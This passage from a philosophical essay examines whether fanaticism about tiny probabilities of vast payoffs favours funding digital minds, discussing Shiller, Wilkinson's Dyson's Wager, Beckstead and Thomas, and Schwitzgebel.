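A fanatic may not be able to rank the projects at all. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) point out that if the universe already contains infinite value, many theories, including total utilitarianism, seem to imply that none of our options is better than any other. The total stays infinite whether we add 10<sup>20</sup> happy minds or save a child from malaria. Infinity obsession avoids this result only if one measures payoffs from a baseline, as Beckstead and Thomas do, and ignores the infinite value that exists anyway.

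### Quantum branches, souls and absurd research

In *Fanatical EAs should support very weird projects*, Shiller (2022) argues that fanatics should support stranger causes than those they usually discuss. "EAs" are effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Shiller assumes a fanatic who roughly maximizes expected utility, and he describes three projects.

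One long shot is to split the universe. On some simple versions of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, certain quantum events divide the universe into branches, each with its own future. If every split doubles the value of what follows, someone who triggers 1,000 splits in succession multiplies that value by 2<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>. Shiller thinks these versions are almost surely wrong, but gives them a probability of at least one in a quintillion (10<sup>−18</sup>). In expectation, the splits would then multiply the value of the future by about 10<sup>283</sup>.

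This payoff is finite, so the project competes with digital minds even for a fanatic who ignores infinite payoffs. If she lowered the probability of the simple theory to 10<sup>−200</sup>, the expected gain would still be about 10<sup>101</sup> times the value of the future, far more than 10<sup>54</sup> digital lives could add. Shiller mentions Wilkinson's positronium research in a footnote and considers it less promising than his own proposals. He suggests that even if positronium computers are possible, it may be better to create many branches and expect our descendants to invent the computers in some of them.

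Another project is evangelism. Shiller doesn't find any religion that promises eternal reward or punishment particularly plausible, but he thinks it would be overconfident to give such religions no chance of being true. If one of them is true, saving a single soul is worth more than ending factory farming forever. He acknowledges that the comparison is difficult because different religions promise infinite rewards for incompatible behaviour.

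The last is "absurdist research", a search for other remote possibilities with even greater payoffs. Almost nobody works on this, and researchers have no good tools for telling a one-in-a-trillion hypothesis from one that is far less likely. Shiller argues that the search could be justified even if it had only a one-in-a-quintillion chance of finding a proposal, and that proposal had only a one-in-a-quintillion chance of success, provided that success would increase the value of the universe exponentially.

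He does not recommend any of this. He accepts the arguments that a fully rational decision procedure has to be fanatical, but concludes that what is rational is not always reasonable. He would rather draw an arbitrary line between two wagers nobody will ever offer him than devote his life to a religion he thinks is almost certainly false. He thinks we should ignore at least some probabilities of around one in a trillion, whatever the stakes.

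### Are the strange projects really better?

One commenter objected to Shiller that the universe branches constantly whatever we do, so we can't create additional branches. One could also weight each branch by its quantum measure, roughly its share of the total probability, so that a split divides value between the branches without increasing it. Shiller responds that these objections would matter only if they were almost certainly right. Being 99.9999% sure that splitting adds no value reduces the expected gain by a factor of only a million.

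Carl Shulman, who thinks the value of outcomes should have an upper limit, replied more generally that Shiller considered enormous consequences only for the acts he highlighted. He argued that if baby universes or limitless computation are possible, an advanced and stable civilisation is far more likely to create them than a donor funding missionaries today. Any plan that includes a very foolish step should have a less foolish alternative with a better chance of achieving the same outcome.

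This objection is strong against the particular projects but weaker against Shiller's main point. He replied that a fanatic might protect humanity so that it could pursue more long shots later, though he found this an odd motivation. Waiting may also be worse than acting now. If each split doubles the value of everything that follows, an early split is worth more than a late one, and Shiller thinks we might have more influence now than our descendants will.

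The donor also has to rank the rival projects by probabilities that she can't estimate well. Russell's example about muggers applies here too. Suppose each long shot is equally likely to have a true probability of 10<sup>−16</sup> or 10<sup>−20</sup>, and her guesses about which is which are no better than chance. The average is about 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup>, and she should use it for every project. Her higher guess is then about twice what it should be, while her lower guess is about 5,000 times too low. Correcting for her errors therefore favors the projects that look least plausible. If she can't tell such probabilities apart, the project with the largest possible payoff has the highest expected value.

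### Flourishing, suffering or nothing

Even after choosing a project, the donor needs to know whether its success would be good. Research that enables vast numbers of digital minds might produce minds that flourish, minds that suffer, or systems that feel nothing.

Suppose that if the research succeeds, there is a 50% chance that the minds will flourish, a 10% chance that they will suffer, and a 40% chance that they will feel nothing. If a suffering life is as bad as a flourishing one is good, success is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 of what it would be worth if the minds were sure to flourish. If a suffering life is five times as bad, the two possibilities cancel out. If it is ten times as bad, the result is −0.5, and the fanatic should try to stop the research. Increasing the number of minds multiplies every result by the same factor, so it can't turn a harmful project into a good one.

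Systems that feel nothing count as zero in this calculation, but they could do harm by taking the place of beings with experiences. Shiller describes how this might happen in *The importance of getting digital consciousness right*. Companies may sell artificial friends and pets that appear to be conscious. People will judge them largely by their behaviour, as they judge cats and dogs, and he sees little prospect that experts will agree on a theory of consciousness within 30 years. Once people regard these systems as friends and family, it will be hard to persuade them otherwise. Companies will then have little reason to build conscious systems if it is easier to build ones that only seem conscious. Most of the future population might then have no experiences without anyone ever finding out.

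Shiller thinks avoiding this outcome may be as important as preventing human extinction. One reader replied that the opposite mistake would be worse, because we might cause astronomical suffering in systems we don't recognise as conscious. Shiller considered this much less likely. He thinks suffering is a specialised state that natural selection produced for creatures with our cognitive limitations, so engineers are unlikely to create it by accident. But he was wary of saying which mistake should worry us more. A fanatic could accept that accidental suffering is improbable and still have to give it priority, if there could be enough of it.

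Shiller suggests measures to influence the kind of minds we create rather than their number. He wants researchers to establish what they collectively know about consciousness and to compare artificial neural networks with brains. He also wants companies to disclose whether they think their products are conscious, and why. In the example above, if such work shifted ten percentage points of probability from suffering to flourishing, it would help no matter how bad the suffering would have been.

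### When opposite possibilities cancel

Some long shots cancel out because we have no more reason to expect a good result than a bad one. A commenter on Shiller's post about strange projects imagined that saying a certain sequence of characters might turn the world into a paradise or a hell. If the evidence for each outcome is equally strong and the outcomes are equally extreme, the donor can ignore both, however high the stakes. The same applies to a god who might reward a particular prayer and an equally plausible one who might punish it.

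Shiller thinks the branching project is different. There is some evidence for theories like many-worlds, and it is hard to think of an equally plausible theory on which the same acts would prevent branching. Research on endless computation is also more likely to help people find a method for it than to stop them from finding one, though they could use the method to create either happiness or misery.

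For a fanatic, rough symmetry between good and bad outcomes may not be enough to cancel them out. Suppose an act has a 1.01 × 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of creating 10<sup>50</sup> good lives and a 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of creating 10<sup>50</sup> equally bad ones. The probabilities differ by only 1%, but the expected difference is worth 10<sup>18</sup> good lives. With infinite payoffs, any difference in probability might be decisive. The calculation may even break down, because an act that could lead to either infinite good or infinite bad has an expected value of infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

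### Cluelessness

Often the donor has evidence that a donation would do good and evidence that it would do harm, but can't tell which is stronger. Funding research on digital minds might lead people to treat them better, but it might also speed up their creation before anyone knows how to treat them well. These possibilities don't cancel out, because they rest on different evidence and there is no reason to think they are equally likely.

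Philosophers call this problem "cluelessness". Hilary Greaves has discussed it for finite stakes, and Beckstead and Thomas think it is worse for the infinity-obsessed, because an inconceivably small change in probability will often determine which option is better. It seems impossible to say whether buying a bednet makes an infinite payoff more or less likely, yet this is effectively the only question that matters to an infinity-obsessed donor.

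Beckstead and Thomas also mention a worry about imprecise probabilities, a version of which Andreas Mogensen has raised for very high finite stakes. Suppose the donor can conclude from the evidence only that funding the research changes the probability of 10<sup>30</sup> good digital lives by somewhere between −10<sup>−20</sup> and +10<sup>−20</sup>. The expected value of the research then ranges from a loss of ten billion lives to a gain of ten billion. On one common rule, an option is wrong only if some alternative is better on every probability in the range. The donor may therefore fund the research or buy the bednets, even if the nets would save a thousand lives.

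Tarsney's permissivism also lets her choose either option, because it leaves gaps in her preferences even when she knows the odds precisely, while Mogensen's worry depends on not knowing them. If researchers learned enough to place the change between +10<sup>−21</sup> and +10<sup>−20</sup>, the research would be worth at least a billion lives. A donor who maximizes expected value would then have to fund it, unless another long shot were better.

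### Would a flourishing civilisation serve every aim?

Beckstead and Thomas suggest that a fanatic may be able to avoid some of these problems by relying on what Nick Bostrom calls an "empirical stabilizing assumption", a factual assumption that the best option for finite payoffs is broadly the best option overall. For example, helping our descendants survive and flourish has a large potential finite payoff, because there could be so many of them. It also improves the chance of an infinite payoff, because a flourishing civilisation would be well placed to achieve one if anyone can. It is hard to see how we could promote infinite payoffs without making our descendants more capable in general.

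Joe Carlsmith's essay *On infinite ethics* reaches a similar conclusion. He currently guesses that we should try to reach a wise and technologically mature future where people understand these questions better and can act on what they learn. Such a civilisation could also discover whether digital minds are conscious and whether computation can continue forever.

The assumption would change the reasons for many ordinary choices even if the choices stayed the same. Beckstead and Thomas note that the main reason to prevent climate change might become that doing so raises the chance that someone eventually creates infinite value. Similarly, the main reason to stop a company from tormenting digital minds might be that a civilisation that allows it is less likely to reach an infinite payoff.

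It would also be suspiciously convenient if such strange premises supported familiar causes. In the comments on *Why I'm a fanatic*, a defence of fanaticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader doubts that they do. The reader argues that a fanatic should prefer a stable totalitarian hellscape to a happy civilisation spread across the stars if the hellscape were slightly more likely to produce infinite value, and suggests that it might be best to fill the universe with computers that search for ways to produce it. The essay's author replies that fanaticism has made him only somewhat more concerned with the long-term future. He thinks one of the more plausible routes to infinite value is that God exists and that helping one another strengthens an eternal relationship, which gives him reason to do conventionally good things.

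A contributor to the discussion of *Effective altruism's implicit epistemology* similarly complains that people usually first judge it ridiculous to hand over the wallet in Pascal's mugging, then look for an explanation of why they shouldn't. The stabilizing assumption could be another such explanation, but for now there is an independent reason to believe it. We know very little about how to achieve an infinite payoff, and almost any serious attempt would need time, knowledge and a civilisation that can correct its mistakes. This reason disappears once our descendants have learned all they can, as in "Infinite research vs. utopia".

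If the assumption is true, it supports work on human survival and some work on digital minds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that a surviving civilisation has a 10% chance of becoming wise enough to create digital minds that flourish and to look for infinite payoffs sensibly. The chance of getting both survival and wisdom is then 8%. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point increases this to 8.1%, while raising the chance of wisdom by one point increases it to 8.8%, a gain eight times as large. The donor should then work on wisdom unless an extra point of it costs more than eight times as much as a point of survival. If survival were less likely and wisdom more likely, an extra point of survival could add more than an extra point of wisdom.

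This argument most favours work on digital minds that our descendants could not do later. Early decisions about which systems count as conscious may be hard to reverse, which is a reason to study the question before people form attachments to these systems or companies build industries around them. There is less reason to create large numbers of digital minds now, since a mature civilisation could create more of them and do it more safely.

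Positronium research also seems better left to our descendants. A civilisation that could build computers out of positronium would probably be better at finding a stable method than researchers with $2,000 today. Without the stipulations of Dyson's Wager, the donor would have to compare the chance that her money leads to a method nobody would otherwise find with the chance that it helps humanity survive long enough to look for one.

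## Do defenders of fanaticism accept what it implies for digital minds?

Wilkinson accepts the verdict in Dyson's Wager, so he accepts that a tiny chance of creating enough blissful digital lives is better than saving someone from malaria for certain. Other writers sympathetic to fanaticism mostly discuss human lives, or value in general. Some of the philosophers who take digital minds most seriously criticize fanaticism.

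### Wilkinson's answers

Wilkinson also describes a harsher version of the wager, in which the $2,000 would save a billion lives instead of one. Expected value theory still favours the positronium research if it might create infinitely many blissful lives, or a large enough finite number. Since he accepts fanaticism and totalism, and assumes that digital lives could be worth as much as ours, he is committed to favouring the research too.

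In an early version of his introduction, he defined fanaticism as the claim that we are rationally required to choose the risky option. In the published version, he says only that the risky option is better, which leaves open whether the donor may still buy bednets.

When he shared the paper online, a reader asked how a fanatic should respond to Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging. He apparently replied that he finds it at least a little plausible that a person's own good has an upper limit, which would let her turn down a wager about her own salvation. He finds no such limit plausible for moral value, so he would accept a moral version of Pascal's wager. He thinks a fanatic can probably avoid the mugging, because the mugger is acting strategically to get what he wants, and a richer decision rule might require her to refuse people who do that. He calls this speculation and offers no specific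 rule.

Another reader suggested that fanaticism might be true in principle but never matter in practice, because huge payoffs are always improbable enough to keep their expected value small. He replied that we do face some choices in which expected value theory gives fanatical verdicts, and that he meant Dyson's Wager as a mostly realistic example. So he doesn't treat the digital lives in the wager as pure fantasy, although he chose them to test a principle about risk, not to recommend a charity.

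### Pascal, Parfit and Hájek

Wilkinson lists Blaise Pascal, Derek Parfit and Alan Hájek as notable people who have defended fanaticism or accepted fanatical verdicts. He adds that even they usually do so only because expected value theory implies it. Someone who accepts fanaticism for this reason would have no reason to keep it if she gave up the theory. While she holds the theory, however, she can use it to calculate exactly how many digital minds would make up for a given low probability. Wilkinson did not intend his own arguments for fanaticism to provide such a number.

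Parfit contributed to the case for digital minds with a point about value, not risk. Shulman and Bostrom cite his observation that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, but easy to imagine a population millions of times larger than ours. They extend it by arguing that population size is only one of several ways digital minds could gain far more than humans from the same resources. A person could accept all of this and still refuse to give up a guaranteed good for a tiny chance of such a population.

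Hájek's position is also more complicated than his place on the list suggests. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson treat extremely low probabilities as one of several problems for Pascal's wager, along with infinite utilities and probabilities that are zero, infinitesimal, imprecise or undefined, and they suggest how the wager might fare given these problems. Beckstead and Thomas note that in earlier work Hájek entertained the view that all prospects with some chance of an infinite payoff are equally good, which could make bednets as good as the infinite version of the positronium research.

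Beckstead and Thomas do not defend fanaticism. They describe timidity, recklessness and intransitivity as all deeply unpalatable and say we are left with a paradox. But they think the best-supported versions of utilitarianism are reckless about creating good lives. This would include the lives of digital minds if those lives could be good, but that is an inference from their view, which they do not assert themselves.

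### A self-described fanatic's case

A self-described fanatic writing on the Effective Altruism Forum defends the view much more enthusiastically. He endorses the arguments about the devil's deals, scale independence and remote civilisations, and adds several others.

One argument for fanaticism uses two assumptions. The first is that for any good you could get for certain, there is a much larger good such that a 99% chance of getting it is better. The second is that if one gamble is better than another, a 99% chance of the first gamble is better than a 99% chance of the second. So, for example, a 99% chance of creating 10,000 happy people is better than creating 1,000 for certain, a 99% chance of a 99% chance of creating 100,000 is better still, and so on. After 2,062 steps, the chance of creating anyone is below one in a billion, but the assumptions still imply that the gamble is better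 than creating 1,000 people for certain.

Someone who thinks utility has an upper limit can reject the first assumption, for the same reason that she eventually refuses the devil's trades. Tail discounters have to reject the second assumption, which is harder to give up. Suppose a tail discounter's threshold is 1%, and she prefers a 1.01% chance of a vast prize to a small benefit for certain. Now suppose that after she chooses, we roll a hundred-sided die, and if it lands on 78, she gets nothing either way. Her chance of the vast prize falls to 0.9999%, which is below her threshold, so she prefers the small benefit. But if the die lands on any other number, she will wish she had chosen the gamble.

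One commenter replied that nearly all the arguments for principles like the second assumption also support extending those principles to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, and that the extended principles imply that utility has a limit. The essayist thinks many principles that work well in finite cases fail in infinite ones. The commenter thinks that exempting infinite cases weakens the original argument at least somewhat.

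Another argument, which the essayist credits to Joe Carlsmith, appeals to the interests of everyone involved. In the example, a trillion people are about to die. Each has a different number from one to a trillion, and we will roll a trillion-sided die and save the person whose number comes up. We could instead save everyone if the die lands on any number from 1 to 100, and nobody otherwise. This raises each person's chance of survival from one in a trillion to one in 10 billion, so it is in everyone's interest. But it replaces the certainty of saving one person with a 99.99999999% chance of saving nobody.

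This is a strong argument for taking a long shot on behalf of people who share the risk, and it would be just as strong if they were a trillion existing digital minds. It doesn't settle Dyson's Wager, because funding the research leaves the person at risk of malaria worse off and can't improve the chances of digital minds that don't yet exist. Extending the argument to that case would require assuming that saving a particular human is no better than saving a randomly chosen digital mind, and that creating a happy mind is as good as saving one.

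The essayist also imagines many copies of us across the universe, all facing the same kind of gamble. If they all maximise expected value, they will almost certainly do better overall than if they all play safe. Wilkinson makes a similar point in reply to Monton, who argues that we live only once and too briefly for long shots to average out. Wilkinson grants that this may justify caution about one's own life. But how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and if enough of them take long shots, some will succeed.

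The reply is weaker for digital minds than for most long shots, because averaging requires that the gambles succeed or fail independently. Whether positronium can support minds depends on the structure of the universe, so if the idea is hopeless for one donor, it is hopeless for all donors in the same universe. Similarly, if computers can't be conscious, everyone who bets on happy digital minds loses. Even if the gambles were independent, it would take about 7 × 10<sup>99</sup> attempts at odds of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> to have a 50% chance of at least one success. Wilkinson thinks the world plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, which would supply enough attempts but would not make them independent.

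The essayist accepts that a fanatic should try above all to make infinite value more likely. He wouldn't normally pay a mugger who claimed to be a wizard, because paying would attract more false wizards and other uses of the money may be more likely to lead to infinite value. But he would pay if he knew that nothing else could affect infinite value. He recommends work on AI safety and on reducing other threats to human survival, partly because a longer future would give more people a chance of reaching heaven. His essay does not single out digital minds as a cause.

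### Strong longtermism

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend strong longtermism, roughly the view that what matters most about our most important choices today is their effect on the far future. They consider the charge of fanaticism one of the strongest objections to this view. In one reply, they cite Wilkinson's paper and suggest that perhaps we should be fanatical on balance.

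This position is much more cautious than the essayist's. It gives longtermists a reply if their argument turns out to depend on tiny probabilities, without claiming that fanaticism is true. It also isn't specific to digital minds, since a vast future population could be biological.

One can also prioritize the far future without being a fanatic. Beckstead's doctoral thesis argued that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important, but Wilkinson reports that both the thesis and work by the philosopher Amanda Askell treat even a weak form of fanaticism as a reason to reject a moral theory.

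### Absurd verdicts as a refutation

Beckstead and Askell use a reductio, an argument that a view must be false because it has absurd consequences. Wilkinson reads Bostrom's dialogue about the mugger in the same way, and he finds it compelling when only the chooser's own interests are at stake. A critic could similarly argue that fanaticism is false because it implies that we should let everyone on Earth die for a 10<sup>−18</sup> chance of a vast digital population, which is absurd.

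Even if prioritizing speculative digital minds is absurd, it doesn't follow that fanaticism is false. Fanaticism leads to this conclusion only when combined with other premises, including that the value of digital lives grows without limit, and one of those could be false instead.

Suppose a critic starts with 50% credence in fanaticism and, independently, 90% credence that digital lives add value without limit. If she then becomes certain that the two aren't both true, without doubting the other premises, her credence in fanaticism should fall to about 9%. If she had started with 10% credence in unlimited digital value, it would fall only to about 47%, and she would mostly blame the assumption about digital minds. The argument therefore works best for people who already think that digital minds matter a great deal.

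She could make the argument clearer by replacing the digital minds with humans. If it seems just as absurd to sacrifice everyone alive for a 10<sup>−18</sup> chance of an enormous human population, the absurdity doesn't depend on the minds being digital, and fanaticism is the natural premise to reject. If only the digital version seems absurd, she has an objection to giving digital minds so much weight.

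Taking the claims of digital minds seriously does not require defending fanaticism. Bostrom wrote the dialogue that critics use against fanaticism, and Shulman thinks the value of outcomes should have an upper limit. Yet in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom hold that most reasonable moral views are vulnerable, to some degree, to the claims of digital super-beneficiaries. They also argue that having several possible routes to such beings makes it more likely that at least one is real. If there were five independent routes, each with a 30% chance of being real, the chance of at least one being real would be 83%. The actual routes are probably not independent, but needing only one of them to be real is still the reverse of a long shot, which typically needs several unlikely things to happen together.

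### Schwitzgebel's fourth option

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, says that Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma leaves out a fourth option, which is to give up on a general theory and reject formal approaches to decision in the cases the trilemma covers. In a slightly simplified version of his example, everything in the observable universe is worth 10<sup>100</sup> units of value. According to standard theory, you should press a button that will almost certainly destroy all of it if you think there is a 1 in 10<sup>25</sup> chance that it will instead create more than 10<sup>125</sup> units. Schwitzgebel thinks we should stop using the theory at this point.

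He compares decision theory to physics. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are both well confirmed and seem completely general, but nobody has reconciled them, and it is reasonable not to apply both to every problem. People made rational choices for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone had a formal theory of choice, and any such theory is a simplified model. Many supporters of decision theory already admit that it fails for the St Petersburg game, so they don't regard it as a universal test of rationality.

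Schwitzgebel previously recommended discounting very small probabilities. He now says there is a vague level of improbability below which we can rationally disregard the theory's implications, and that he did not want a precise threshold below which every probability counts as zero. He also thinks we can disregard the extremely distant future, and he declines to say exactly where either boundary lies.

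The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues more formally that we may ignore tiny probabilities. Real people can't work out probabilities with perfect precision, so any rule they follow must allow a margin of error. If a rule lets us ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, it must also let us ignore those with a probability below some small ε. Wilkinson replies that this new rule needs a margin of error too, which would let us ignore probabilities below 2ε, then 3ε, and so on. If ε is one in a million, we could ignore everything after a million steps. Schwitzgebel can resist this reasoning better than someone with a formal rule, because he never claimed that his permission to ignore tiny probabilities extends by equal steps. He also thinks formal models fail to capture vagueness in general.

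In the comments on the post, the philosopher Richard Chappell objects that reasoning informally does not avoid the problem, because any complete set of dispositions for responding to the devil's offers will be timid, reckless or intransitive, whether or not one writes it down as a theory. If these cases have no right answer, the problem lies with what we ought to do, not with formal theories about it.

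Schwitzgebel answers that he can reasonably decline to commit himself in advance. He thinks he should take the devil's early offers and refuse the extreme ones, but also that transitivity is generally a reasonable principle. There might be a most reasonable thing to do if he ever met the devil, but he doesn't know now what it would be. He also isn't sure he understands the offer, since someone who lived for 10<sup>500</sup> years might not still be him in the sense that matters, and additional years might not simply add value.

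This is a fair reason not to trust a calculation about 10<sup>500</sup> years of one person's life. It is less convincing for the version of the trades where the prize is saving more people, each for an ordinary life. Chappell's point also still applies to anyone who has to choose. Under Beckstead and Thomas's definition, someone who permanently declined to rank one gamble above the other would count as timid.

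Schwitzgebel's approach would let the donor disregard the positronium research, at odds of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, but not a risk of several per cent that an AI system can suffer. It is less useful for probabilities in between. He illustrates discounting with a threshold of 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, and a donor who used it would still have to consider a 10<sup>−18</sup> chance of creating digital minds that matter.

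### Do we misjudge small probabilities?

The reductio fails if fanaticism's verdicts seem absurd only because people handle probabilities badly. Wilkinson cites the jurors who ignored large differences in false-positive rates, and another study whose subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. People also make well-known mistakes in less extreme cases, such as ignoring base rates and expecting a run of bad luck to make good luck more likely.

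The essayist who calls himself a fanatic adds evidence that people respond weakly to differences between large numbers. In one survey, people would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and only $88 to save 200,000. We may therefore not appreciate how much better it would be to help 10<sup>30</sup> digital minds than 10<sup>20</sup>.

Beckstead and Thomas also allow that recklessness may seem worse than it is. Arbitrarily large payoffs are hard to comprehend, and anyone facing such high stakes in a realistic case would naturally wonder whether the evidence was reliable, or whether they were hallucinating or being tricked. These doubts could affect our reaction to an example even when its description rules them out. In practice, though, the doubts are often justified, so a donor's reluctance to act on a story about 10<sup>54</sup> future minds may reflect reasonable doubts about the story.

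The experiments show that people are insensitive to differences between small probabilities, which can lead them to overvalue long shots as well as ignore them. In a study that the essayist cites, people were willing to pay the same average premium to insure against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. If this was the right price for the first risk, it was 100 times too high for the last. A donor could likewise overvalue long shots involving digital minds. If she hears "a tiny chance" and imagines one in a million when the true figure is 10<sup>−18</sup>, she gives the possibility a trillion times too much weight.

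The evidence could also undermine one of the arguments for fanaticism. Each of the devil's trades looks attractive partly because a 0.1% drop in probability seems negligible. If people are wrong to dismiss a 1% risk, they may also be wrong to dismiss a 0.1% drop. Wilkinson's argument about ancient Egypt is less vulnerable to this objection because it relies on general principles rather than reactions to particular gambles.

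The experiments are weaker evidence against the considered intuition of someone who understands the odds, such as Wilkinson's intuition about Dyson's Wager. That intuition could be a bias that survives reflection, as some visual illusions do, but the evidence about jurors doesn't show that it is.

### Are intuitions about digital minds open to the same doubt?

Someone who rejects a long shot on digital minds may be reacting to the low probability, the large number of minds, or the fact that they are digital. She can find out which by considering choices that lack some of these features. In each choice, she can save one human being or take the alternative, and she assumes that any digital minds involved are conscious and would otherwise die.

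| Alternative to saving one human | Tiny probability | Huge number | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10<sup>−18</sup> chance of saving 10<sup>20</sup> humans | yes | yes | no |
| Saving 10<sup>20</sup> digital minds for certain | no | yes | yes |
| Saving one digital mind for certain | no | no | yes |

If she rejects the first alternative, she objects to long shots in general, and the evidence about probabilities and large numbers applies to her objection. If she accepts the first but rejects the second, the reason can't be poor judgment of probabilities. It is also unlikely to be a failure to appreciate the number, since the first case involves the same number. She probably thinks digital minds matter less than humans, or that there is a limit to how much they can matter together.

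She might also doubt that the digital minds are conscious, even though the example says they are. That doubt could be a bias too, but showing this would take different evidence. One could argue that we are slow to recognise minds unlike our own, but an artificial friend that talks like a person might easily convince us that it has feelings when it has none. 80,000 Hours warns that we could make major errors in both directions, by neglecting vast numbers of AI systems that matter or by worrying about systems that don't. So even if our intuitions about machines are unreliable, correcting them might make us care about digital minds either more or less.

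The last row is the simplest test of how much she thinks a digital mind matters. If she would save the human over the digital mind even when she is sure that both would suffer equally and lose equally good lives, her preference has nothing to do with small probabilities or large numbers. Studies of jurors and insurance buyers can't show whether this preference is a prejudice or a correct judgment about what she owes to other humans.
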